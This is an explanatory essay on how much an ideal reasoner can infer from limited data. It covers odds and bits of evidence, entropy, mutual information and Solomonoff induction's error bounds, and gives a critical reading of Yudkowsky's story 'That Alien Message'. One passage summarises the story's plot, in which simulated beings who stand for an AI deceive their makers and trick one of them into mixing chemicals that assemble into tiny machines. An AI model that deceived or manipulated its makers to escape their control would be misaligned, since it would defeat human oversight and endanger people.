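# How much an ideal reasoner could learn from small amounts of data

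## What does it mean to extract information from data?

How much could anyone infer from a fixed, perhaps small, amount of data about the world that produced it? This question arises in statistics, information theory and the philosophy of science. Two people can infer very different amounts from the same holiday photograph. One sees a beach, while the other works out the country, the season and the rough time of day from the plants, the shadows and the number plate of a parked car. Since the image is the same, the difference must lie in what each person already knew and how well each reasoned from it. A better observer might infer still more, which raises the questions of whether there is a best possible observer and how much even that observer could infer.

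AI systems have made the example less hypothetical. In 2025, users asked OpenAI's o3 model to work out where photographs were taken from the images alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a blog post, collects their trials. For a picture of a flag among rocks on a trekking trail in Nepal, o3 answered "Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep", with a margin of 8 km. For a picture of a New Jersey theme park, it answered Southern California, which was 3,800 km off. The post's rule of thumb is that the model did well on places that tourists often photograph and worse on a house in Michigan or a street in Siberia. How much an observer can learn from an image depends heavily on what the observer already knows.

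### Odds and bits of evidence

To put numbers on this, a hypothesis has to describe how the data come about precisely enough to give every possible observation a probability. "This is Nepal" does that only when combined with an account of what photographs from Nepal tend to look like. The prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability after taking the data into account. The likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict an observation. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

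Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the theorem with American mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. People aged 75 or older made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of about ten. Learning that the person was in this age group therefore raises the odds of death to roughly 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%. Although this is good evidence, the person most likely survived, because the prior was so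 low.

The more extreme a prior is, the more evidence of a given strength it takes to overcome it. If a hypothesis has prior odds of one to a million, and independent observations each favour it ten to one, six of them bring it to even odds.

| Observations so far | Odds | Probability | Bits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1 : 10 | 9% | 16.6 |
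| 6 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 100 : 1 | 99% | 26.6 |

Six observations that each multiply the odds by ten raise them by a factor of a million, which brings a hypothesis that started at a million to one against only to even odds. This calculation requires the observations to be independent in the sense that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning some of the results doesn't help us predict the others. Six newspapers that reprint one agency report therefore count as a single observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so an observation that every competitor predicted as well as the hypothesis did leaves the odds unchanged.

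The last column of the table uses logarithms. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends log odds for this reason as a way to grasp the strength of evidence. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. If a coin comes up heads, that is one bit of evidence that it has two heads rather than being fair. Ten heads in a row are ten bits, a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1. A tenfold likelihood ratio is 3.32 bits.

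In *How Much Evidence Does It Take*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses a lottery to show how bits measure evidence. There are 131,115,985 possible combinations, and a black box always beeps for the winning one and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep from each independent box provides two bits of evidence that a ticket is the winner. A losing ticket has only about one chance in a million of making all ten boxes beep, but there are so many losing tickets that over a hundred would pass, so it isn't safe to stop at the first ticket that does. Beeps from fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, bring the odds to 2 to 1 in the ticket's favour, and a buyer who wants less than a 1% chance of error needs 34 bits.

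People get this much information all the time in everyday life. Before a stranger gives his name, the odds that it is Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. After he says it is, most people would accept a bet on it at 20 to 1. In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Xu calculates that this short reply provides roughly 24 bits. The listener can learn so much from it because they already know that people nearly always give their correct name when asked.

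### Entropy and mutual information

Odds describe what an observation has done to a hypothesis. What a reasoner can expect from an observation still to come is an average, and information theory provides the means to calculate it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of the field, defined the entropy of an uncertain quantity X as

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

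where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. The term log₂ (1/p(x)) measures how surprising that value would be, and entropy is the average surprise. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A head carries 0.15 bits and a tail 3.32, and the average is 0.469 bits a toss, against exactly 1 bit for a fair coin. Shannon showed that entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and that with n possible outcomes it is largest, at log₂ n, when all of them are equally likely. A quantity with two possible values can therefore never have an entropy above one bit.

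Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity, Y, reduces the entropy of another, X, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The information a reasoner can expect to gain about X by learning Y is H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after learning Y. This always equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), which gives a quick proof of the basic limit on learning. Let X be which hypothesis is true, and let Y be a yes-or-no observation. H(Y) is at most one bit and H(Y|X) can't be negative, so no reasoner, however intelligent, can expect to learn more than one bit about X from Y.

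The limit applies to the average, not to each case. Suppose that exactly one of 1,048,576 hypotheses is true and that all are equally likely at the start. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the entropy is 20 bits. The question "Is it number seven?" would yield all 20 bits if the answer were yes, but the chance of that is below one in a million, so the question yields about 0.00002 bits on average. A question that splits the candidates into equal halves yields one bit whatever the answer. Because no yes-or-no question can yield more than one bit on average, any strategy needs at least 20 questions on average to identify the true hypothesis. Halving the candidates each time takes exactly 20, while checking them one at a time takes about half a million on average.

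Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *That Alien Message* that nobody can expect one additional bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If the bit answers a yes-or-no question, and the hypotheses that imply a yes hold a share q of the probability, then a yes has probability q and eliminates 1 − q, while a no has probability 1 − q and eliminates q. The expected amount eliminated is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

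Unreliable answers make the search longer. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, the errors have the same entropy as Stone's biased coin, so even the best question yields only 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits. Near-certainty then takes at least about 38 questions.

The two calculations seem to conflict because they use the word "bit" for two different measures. Six observations that each multiply the odds by ten amount to 19.9 bits and end at even odds, whereas 20 bits of answers end in certainty. Commenters on Yudkowsky's lottery essay noticed the same discrepancy. A bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, while each answer in the search doubles its probability. These are practically the same for a very improbable hypothesis and differ only near the end. From a probability of one half, doubling the odds leads to two thirds, while an answer that rules out the last rival leads to one,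 which makes that answer infinitely strong in terms of odds. Real observations are noisy, may be mistaken, and seldom rule anything out completely, so odds are usually the better measure for them.

### Raw bits and informative bits

The size of a computer file is also measured in bits, but these are binary digits, not bits of information. A photograph of one million pixels, with 24 binary digits for each pixel, takes up 24 million binary digits before compression. If the photographer leaves the lens cap on, the uncompressed file is just as large but contains no information about the scene. Stone compares confusing binary digits with bits of information to mistaking a pint bottle for a pint of milk. The bottle may be full or empty, just as a binary digit can carry anything from zero to one bit of information on average.

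A perfectly black image would compress to almost nothing, but a real camera sensor produces faint random speckle even in the dark. A photo taken with the lens cap on may therefore have high entropy and resist compression, even though its mutual information with the scene is zero. So high entropy doesn't show that there is anything to learn from the data. How much one can learn depends on the mutual information between the data and the specific thing one wants to know. The dark photo is useless for working out where it was taken, but it holds some information about the sensor's temperature and a good deal about whether the lens cap was on.

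Ordinary data lie between the extremes. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only patterns that extend over about eight letters, so the structure of the language determines about half of what anyone writes. Neighbouring pixels in a blue sky are even more predictable. A second copy of a photograph doubles the raw bits but adds no information. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky accordingly treats it as part of the theoretical limit that a redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version.

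He adds that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has zero correlation across the worlds that the reasoner imagines. Strictly, the condition should be zero mutual information. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, a bit that records only whether it is zero has no correlation with the number but still narrows it down. The reference to imagined worlds matters because mutual information depends on the probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses and on what those hypotheses predict. The length of a shadow carries information about latitude only for someone whose hypotheses connect the two, so two people can learn very different amounts from the same photograph.

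### Three meanings of learning

"Learning from data" can mean predicting the next observation, thinking of the right hypothesis, or becoming confident that the hypothesis is right. In the history of the tides, these happened at different times. Sailors and people in harbour towns could predict high water from past records long before anyone had a sound theory of it. Kepler suggested in 1609 that the Moon's attraction draws the sea, but Galileo, though a good reasoner, dismissed the idea. People had good reason to be confident in Kepler's idea only once they had Newton's theory of gravity.

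The amounts of evidence differ as well. Anyone can predict without evidence that the next lottery ticket will lose, and will almost certainly be right. It takes about 27 bits of evidence to raise the winning combination to even odds against all the others combined, and about 34 to be 99% sure of it. Zack_M_Davis observes in *Amount of Evidence* that a complicated or improbable hypothesis needs a lot of evidence just to stand out from competing theories, and more to be justified. This distinction is easy to miss in claims about what a mind could learn from very little data. Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would arrive at general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple is about thinking of the theory, and he allows that Newtonian mechanics might still be the dominant hypothesis at that stage.

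### Ideal and bounded reasoners

For people, thinking of the hypothesis is often the hardest part. An ideal reasoner, an imagined one that has unlimited computing power and weighs every hypothesis correctly, would not have this difficulty because it considers every hypothesis from the start. The standard formal version is Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all computable hypotheses. For such a reasoner, "thinking of" a hypothesis can only mean that the hypothesis's posterior probability is no longer negligible.

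Every person and every AI system is a bounded reasoner, with finite time and computing power. Entropy and mutual information don't depend on those limits. The printed clues of a Sudoku puzzle determine the number in every empty square, so the completed grid gives an ideal reasoner no further information, but a person may need half an hour to fill it in. Similarly, Zack_M_Davis argues that a hypothetical Bayesian superintelligence could state exactly how far an observation supports a hypothesis, but that the true calculation is usually intractable in practice. Mutual information therefore limits how much both ideal and bounded reasoners can learn, and a bounded reasoner may learn far less than that limit.

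The height of that ceiling matters to debates about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly all fields. If the ceiling is far above human performance, such a system might be able to infer from scarce data what people have learned only through long experiment. If it is low, the system would have to wait for new observations much as people do. Lawrence (2026), in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, likens promises of a superintelligence singularity to promises of perpetual motion, arguing that information processing has physical limits. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from sensory data but thinks human science has come nowhere near it.

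## What does the story of the alien message claim?

In his May 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that human science falls far short of the limit. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, some of the stars begin to change in brightness, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes reach Earth 1.005 seconds apart, even though the stars are scattered across the galaxy and their light has taken very different times to arrive. Nobody can find a pattern in the stars' positions, which leaves only the sequence of brightenings and dimmings, in effect a binary message that arrives at about one digit per second.

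Yudkowsky gives the numbers and names many of the methods people use on the message, so a reader can check how much people could really learn from some of the inferences.

### Decoding the first grid

The analysts first look for redundancy. When they line up the first 32 bits with the next 32, only 7 differ, and the third group of 32 differs from the second in only 9 places. Two strings of 32 fair coin tosses would differ in 16 places on average, and in 7 or fewer about once in a thousand tries. So after 96 bits, or a minute and a half, people know that the message is not compressed. Some blocks of eight bits also appear more often than others, but only when the blocks start at multiples of eight. Each group of 32 therefore looks like four eight-bit numbers.

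After nearly five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message begins to repeat itself approximately. The first 16,384 bits make 512 groups of 32, so the repeat starts with the 513th group, which differs from the first in only six bits. The obvious explanation is a grid with 512 cells to a row, so that the 513th cell lies directly below the first. The same problem arises outside fiction. In 1974, the Arecibo radio telescope sent a drawing into space as a string of 1,679 bits, and anyone who received it would first have to work out the shape of the picture. Hutson (2023), in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, describes a method that looks for order in such a string and could reveal the number and size of a message's dimensions.

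Each cell contains four numbers, so the message looks like a colour picture by aliens with four primary colours. But on average a cell resembles its neighbour to the side more than its neighbour below. In a flat picture on a square grid, the difference between two cells should grow with the straight-line distance between them, so cells one step apart should differ equally on average, whether the step is across or down. The people in the story take the asymmetry as a sign of something stranger than a picture, but it is a weak sign by itself, because a camera with oblong pixels would produce it too.

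Nobody has told them how eight bits stand for a number, either. They look for the encoding that gives neighbouring cells the closest values, and settle on one that runs from −64 to 191. Bits that arrive later also fit this encoding, which is stronger support than the original fit because those bits weren't used to choose it. Statisticians also look for cells that screen others off. If a cell's neighbours predict it so well that cells further away add nothing, this is a clue to which parts of the grid directly affect each other. The four numbers matter in these relationships, so they can't just record the colours of surfaces.

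The stars stop after seven weeks and 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Years later two theories survive. According to one, the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. According to the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours.

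A sufficiently complicated model can fit any data its makers have already seen, and people in the story regard the elaborate models of the whole grid as probably worthless. To test such theories, the civilisation occasionally shows the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message, and checks how well their models predict the rest. The students independently arrive at both leading theories and never improve on them.

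This procedure is sound, and real statisticians use it. The weak point is an earlier step, the largest single inference in the story. Yudkowsky describes the clues and the five-dimensional theory, but he doesn't show how anyone gets from one to the other.

### From a picture to laws of motion

A second grid begins ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits cover only four cells, but they are enough for people to see that the grid fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata. So few bits can decide between the theories because the theories make different predictions about them. If one theory correctly predicts all 128 with near-certainty and a rival gives each of them even odds, together they provide about 128 bits of evidence for the first theory over the rival.

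Physicists then look for the laws that govern the movement. One group isolates itself with the first 32 rows of the second grid and writes down equations that seem elegant. These predict the remaining rows well, but they are incomplete and wouldn't be enough to specify a universe. The third grid, which arrives another decade later, forces a major revision, because it takes three snapshots to show whether an object's speed has changed. If the object is at x₁, x₂ and x₃ at equal intervals, its acceleration is proportional to x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁. The fourth grid could reveal changes in the acceleration, but these don't seem to matter, and the next three grids look almost exactly as people expect.

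Over the following millennia, the frames show tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures are not very intelligent. They talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers.

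A later commenter thought the plot of *That Alien Message* undercut its lesson, since the people in it learn the laws of a universe from three frames and then little more than the word "rock" from the next hundred thousand. The objection has some merit, because once a theory predicts each new frame almost perfectly, further frames add little information about that theory, however many bits they contain. Rapid early progress is a poor guide to how much later frames will add.

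### The moral and the apple

Yudkowsky concludes from the story that even Einstein was nowhere "within a million light-years of making efficient use of sensory data". Yudkowsky's preceding essay, *Einstein's Speed*, prepares for this conclusion by pointing out that Einstein used the anomaly in Mercury's orbit only to check a theory he had reached by other means.

Almost immediately afterward, Yudkowsky says that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it "had seen the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky says it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics ...". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed how a bent blade of grass holds its shape. His reasons are that the physics of our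 universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it.

People have read the sentence in two ways. On the weak reading, general relativity is one of the theories that the superintelligence takes seriously after three frames. On the strong reading, the superintelligence infers the theory with some confidence. In 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued against a version of the strong claim, in which three frames of an apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. titotal admits that Yudkowsky might only mean that the AI would invent the equations during idle mathematical play, without deducing them, but thinks the wording implies deduction.

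Yudkowsky concedes that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis, which counts against the strong reading, that the superintelligence would be confident in general relativity. But titotal is right that merely inventing general relativity as a hypothesis isn't enough. If the superintelligence would have written down the equations without seeing the apple, the apple is irrelevant. The weak reading is a claim about the data only if the three frames raise general relativity from a negligible probability to one worth attention, and Yudkowsky gives no figure for either probability.

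The two readings could require similar amounts of evidence, measured in bits. Suppose general relativity starts with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰. Raising it to one in a thousand takes about 90 bits, and raising it from there to 99% takes only 17 more. But if Newtonian mechanics is the leading rival, those last 17 bits have to come from observations on which the two theories disagree. Footage of an apple could make the weak reading true without ever supporting the strong one, no matter how many frames it had.

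The story doesn't illustrate either reading very closely. Its people use four grids, about two megabytes in all, before their predictions settle, and they find equations for the movement of objects they can see. Millennia later they still don't fully know the physics of the other universe. Nothing they discover corresponds to general relativity, a deeper theory that agrees with a simpler one in almost every ordinary observation.

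### How high Yudkowsky puts the limit

Yudkowsky was answering people who told him that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite sensory data. He agrees, and gives three conditions that information theory suggests. They concern how much probability a bit can eliminate, redundant messages and uncorrelated quantities. But he objects that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound is a familiar size. His example is a supernova, whose power is bounded but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

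The comparison shows that a limit can be enormous, but not that it is enormous for a particular recording, such as a photograph taken with the lens cap on.

Yudkowsky suggests imagining the ideal as unlimited computing power that simulates every possible universe with simple physics and picks out those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. The message reveals anything that correlates with the flicker across those universes, with simpler universes weighted more heavily. The civilisation in the story comes nowhere near this ideal. Yudkowsky would like to say that nobody, not even a superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using their sensory information efficiently. He doesn't trust himself to set limits for such minds, but he would bet on it at odds that are not very extreme. His claim about the apple therefore only places a superintelligence somewhere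 in the wide range between Einstein and the ideal, and we can't work out where from how much an ideal reasoner could learn.

Early commenters on *That Alien Message* tested the condition about uncorrelated quantities on a video of a falling rock. Nick doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from it, since many different alien species might have made the same video. Marcello replied with a list of things the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and, from the camera's three colour channels, the colours its makers see. Another commenter objected that the AI would already have to know about planets, minerals and optics. Marcello answered that it could, in principle, try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that explained the video best, though he granted that nobody has that much computing power. A further reply pointed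 out that, even with that much power, many different psychologies could evolve among creatures with three-colour vision on a planet of that size.

### What Yudkowsky stipulates

The signal in the story is unusually easy to read because it has two unmistakable levels, perfectly regular timing and, as far as anyone notices, no errors. A commenter on *Challenge*, an online post about decoding an alien message, says that bursts of noise would wipe out parts of a realistic transmission. The recipients would then have to find the rate at which the symbols arrive, recover the sequence and repair the errors before they could start working out the meaning.

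The people also have ten years to study each frame, and at the start nearly all the world's scientists work on the problem. The long intervals give them more time to think but no more data, and an AI could likewise record three frames and consider them for as long as it liked. Still, the story describes the result of an immense effort.

More of the objections concern what these people know beforehand. They already have physics, computers and the mathematics of higher dimensions. Soon after *That Alien Message* appeared, a commenter called Caledonian argued that human minds can analyse the signal only because they grew up with far richer sensory data. He thought an Einstein who ran on a fast computer and saw one frame per decade would go mad. Another commenter called the analogy a bit disingenuous, because the Einsteins can compare the message with a whole world of their own, which turns out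 to be much like the one outside.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this in the story's commentary. He argues that minds that had never seen three dimensions projected onto two would still think of the idea, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces. They would also have invented calculus to solve optimisation problems, even if they had never seen anything accelerate. This argument is hard to weigh, since every mathematician in history has lived among moving objects. Another commenter replied that an AI with internet access would start with all of humanity's knowledge anyway. That is a reasonable point about AI, but making it means giving up the claim that a few frames are enough by themselves.

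In September 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version of *That Alien Message*, which Arthur Frost adapted and Yudkowsky reviewed. It leaves out the apple and makes another assumption explicit, as the people assume from the outset that mathematical regularities govern the data and tend to be simple. Frost makes bolder claims than the original about the results, and has the young marvel at "practically the entire physics of another universe from four images". He is also less careful about the limit, saying that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty, whereas Yudkowsky's limit applies only on average. The sixteen million bits he counts in four grids are raw binary digits, and such a repetitive message must contain far less information.

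Above all, the five-dimensional theory is correct in the story because Yudkowsky decides that it is. Several readers thought of *His Master's Voice*, a novel by Stanisław Lem in which scientists study a message from the stars and largely fail to understand it. Neither ending is evidence of what would happen. One commenter on *That Alien Message* warned others not to change their beliefs because of a work of fiction, and another replied that such stories help counter the habit of treating whatever one can't imagine as impossible. That defence is fair, but it only answers a bad argument against Yudkowsky's claim and doesn't support the claim itself.

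Some readers wanted a real test. In 2008 a commenter called Pearson proposed giving a picture of bent grass to a program that approximates Solomonoff induction, and was told that any AI capable of passing would be too dangerous to play with. In June 2022 *Contest*, a puzzle on the internet forum LessWrong, tested people instead. It gave readers two weeks to explain how an unlabelled binary file had been produced. Working together, they noticed that the file made sense as a list of 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format, and that many of the numbers were half of an earlier number or the negative of the one before. One reader then found that the list starts with three numbers and grows by halving a number or combining two neighbours. He wrote a short program that used this rule and reproduced the file exactly.

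So people with ordinary computers can sometimes recover the complete process behind a strange file of about 134,000 bits, a thirtieth the size of one grid in the story. A sceptic whose doubts had helped prompt the contest was still disappointed. He had argued that ambiguity makes arbitrary binary files hard to decode, and had expressly excluded trivial encodings such as this one. The file also contained a tiny program's entire output, without noise, whereas a webcam records a small, blurred part of what happens in front of it.

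## How quickly would an ideal reasoner learn?

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner in *That Alien Message* simulates every simple universe and keeps the ones that match the data. Ray Solomonoff, the American researcher who founded algorithmic information theory, had published a precise version of this idea in 1964. In 1978 he proved a limit on its total prediction error, which depends on how complicated the source of the data is. This does not prove that a few webcam frames are enough to learn physics, because the limit applies to the total error and not to the amount of data needed to learn the source.

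### Kolmogorov complexity

A thousand 9s in a row and a thousand random digits take up the same space on paper. But one short line of code can print the 9s, while the shortest program for the random digits has to contain all of them. With this example Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, introduce Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object:

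K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and p is a program that makes it output x. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff introduced this measure to help with his theory of prediction. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom it is named, arrived at it independently. No program can calculate K for every x. The value of K also depends on the choice of U, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice can make the error limits arbitrarily large.

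A hypothesis also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities it gives to observations. This can be much smaller than the complexity of the data. "These are tosses of a fair coin" is a very short hypothesis, although writing down the results of a thousand tosses usually takes about a thousand bits.

### Solomonoff induction

In Solomonoff induction, every computable hypothesis gets a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity of that hypothesis. Each extra bit of program therefore halves the weight. For the weights to add up to no more than one, the programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The probability that the reasoner gives to a string x is then a weighted sum over all the hypotheses:

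ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability of x according to the hypothesis ν. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares ξ for the string followed by 1 with ξ for the string followed by 0. Bayes' theorem does the rest, shifting weight towards the hypotheses that predicted each observation well.

Rathmanner and Hutter also describe another way to derive practically the same predictor. It uses the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when its program is made of random coin tosses. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰ and a particular 30-bit program with probability 2⁻³⁰, so shorter programs contribute more to the total probability even though every toss is fair.

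The full method involves infinitely many hypotheses, but four are enough to show how it works. Suppose that each predicts one definite sequence and that their programs have the following lengths.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Weight | Predicted sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 bits | 16/64 | 111111… |
| Alternate 1 and 0 | 3 bits | 8/64 | 101010… |
| Repeat 110 | 4 bits | 4/64 | 110110… |
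| Repeat 1101 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 110111… |

The weights add up to 29/64, but only their proportions matter for prediction. In this example, the real source is the last hypothesis, so the data begin 110111. At each step, the reasoner guesses the bit whose hypotheses have more total weight, sees the real bit and discards every hypothesis that doesn't match it.

| Step | Probability of a 1 | Guess | Real bit | Weight left |
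|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 29/64 |
| 2 | 72% | 1 | 1 | 21/64 |
| 3 | 76% | 1 | 0 | 5/64 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 5/64 |
| 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 5/64 |
| 6 | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1/64 |

The reasoner makes two mistakes, at the third and sixth bits, and after that only the true hypothesis is left. It learns nothing from the fourth and fifth bits, because the two hypotheses left at that point both predicted them. In the full version, rivals would always remain, such as a program that repeats 1101 a thousand times and then does something else. Such a program needs extra bits to specify the change, so it starts with less weight.

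### Why the number of mistakes has a limit

Suppose a deterministic program of K bits generates the data. The corresponding hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and gives probability 1 to everything that happens, so its contribution to ξ stays at 2⁻ᴷ. Since ξ sums the contributions of all the hypotheses, it gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, however long the sequence gets.

The probability of a sequence is also the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. If the reasoner always guesses the more probable bit and is wrong, it must have given the real bit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, and no later success can raise it again. After m mistakes the probability is at most 2⁻ᵐ, but it is also at least 2⁻ᴷ, so

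m ≤ K

and the reasoner makes at most K mistakes, even if the data go on for ever. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this argument for any prior, with the number of halvings that lead from 1 to the prior weight of the truth in place of K. In the example with four hypotheses, the truth had a weight of 1/64, which allows six mistakes. The reasoner made only two because each of them removed more than three quarters of the remaining weight.

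Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that we can't expect a better limit for binary data, since we learn at most one bit about the source at each step. Consider a source that outputs k bits chosen by coin tosses and then only zeros. Its program must contain those k bits and need not be much longer, so K is close to k. Any predictor gets about half of those bits wrong on average, so it will make about K/2 mistakes on some sources.

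### Data with noise in them

Few real sources are deterministic. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, even someone who knows this will guess wrong half the time for ever, so counting mistakes is no longer a good way to measure learning. Solomonoff's theorem instead compares the probabilities that the reasoner gives with the true ones. Let y be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given the data so far, and z the probability that the reasoner gives it. If some computable hypothesis of complexity K describes the source correctly, then

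expected total of (y − z)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35 K

apart from a constant that depends on the universal computer. Some authors add up the squared errors for both possible values of the bit, which doubles the figure.

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter) and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) both give the proof. It starts, as before, from the fact that the true hypothesis μ is one of the terms in the sum, so ξ(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ times μ(x) for every string x. This property, called dominance, means that no data can provide more than K bits of evidence for the true hypothesis over the reasoner's own mixture.

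The average amount of such evidence, when the data come from μ, is the relative entropy of μ and ξ. Because the probability of a string is a product, its logarithm is a sum, so the total relative entropy splits into one contribution for each step. These contributions can't be negative, and they total at most K bits. A standard inequality shows that the relative entropy at a single step, measured with natural logarithms, is at least 2(y − z)². K bits is K ln 2 in natural units, and dividing by two gives the theorem.

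A limit on the total squared error still allows many small errors. For a source with a complexity of 8,000 bits, the total is at most about 2,770. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds only 0.01 to that total, so the reasoner could be off by 0.1 about 277,000 times. Goldberg and colleagues give the same relationship as a rule of thumb: predictions are within ε of the true probabilities at most steps once the number of observations far exceeds the program length divided by ε². The guarantee applies to the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a tiny average gap between an approximation and the mixture can allow errors that grow exponentially with K.

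Hutter noticed that Solomonoff's theorem left a gap. If an informed predictor, one that knows the true probabilities, had a chance of error that shrank like 1/n², it would make a finite number of errors in all. The theorem would still permit Solomonoff induction a chance of error that shrank like 1/n, and those errors add up to infinity. Hutter closed the gap by proving that the expected number of extra errors is less than

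H + √(2EH)

where E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors and H is at most about K ln 2. Both predictors here choose their guesses at random, in proportion to the probabilities they give. With K at 8,000 bits, if the informed predictor makes a million errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 111,000 more, an excess of 11%. By the time the informed predictor has made 100 million, the excess is about 1%.

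All this assumes that the source has a finite description. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.7 has one, but a physical quantity may not, and a reasoner then has to estimate it to ever more decimal places. Chernov and colleagues note that when observations are independent and come from the same source, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Stating a number between 0 and 1 to within 1/√n takes log₂ √n bits, which is half of log₂ n. A thousand tosses therefore reveal about five bits of a coin's bias and a million tosses about ten, and each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many tosses. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the error limit for such sources also grows with the logarithm of n instead of staying finite.

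This is little to give up for good predictions. But a million tosses of a nearly fair coin contain almost a million bits of entropy, and only about ten of those bits are information about its bias.

### A kilobyte of physics and a webcam frame

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives predicting a webcam's next images as an example of a problem that the method could solve. If the laws of physics fit into a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, an ideal reasoner would make at most about 8,000 mistakes. A single colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has 7,372,800 raw bits, over 900 times as many as the program. Three frames have about 22 million. On these figures, the reasoner would seem to have far more data than it needs.

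The conclusion is too strong to be right. If 8,000 bits of an image were enough to learn 8,000 bits of physics, the reasoner could learn that physics from the first half of the top row of pixels, which might show only sky.

One error in the comparison is that its value of K is too low. The mistake limit applies to a program that outputs the data exactly, so the program must contain or compute everything that shapes the data. Besides the laws of motion, that includes the apple and the tree, the light, the lens, the file format and the camera's place in the world. Chernov and colleagues consider a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has about 6.3 million raw bits, and remark that the complexity of an interesting picture is often only 10 to 100 times less than its raw size. By that estimate, a webcam frame has a complexity of between 74,000 and 740,000 bits. The kilobyte of physics would be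 between about 1% and 11% of what the reasoner must learn to reproduce that frame, and the limit on mistakes would be correspondingly higher.

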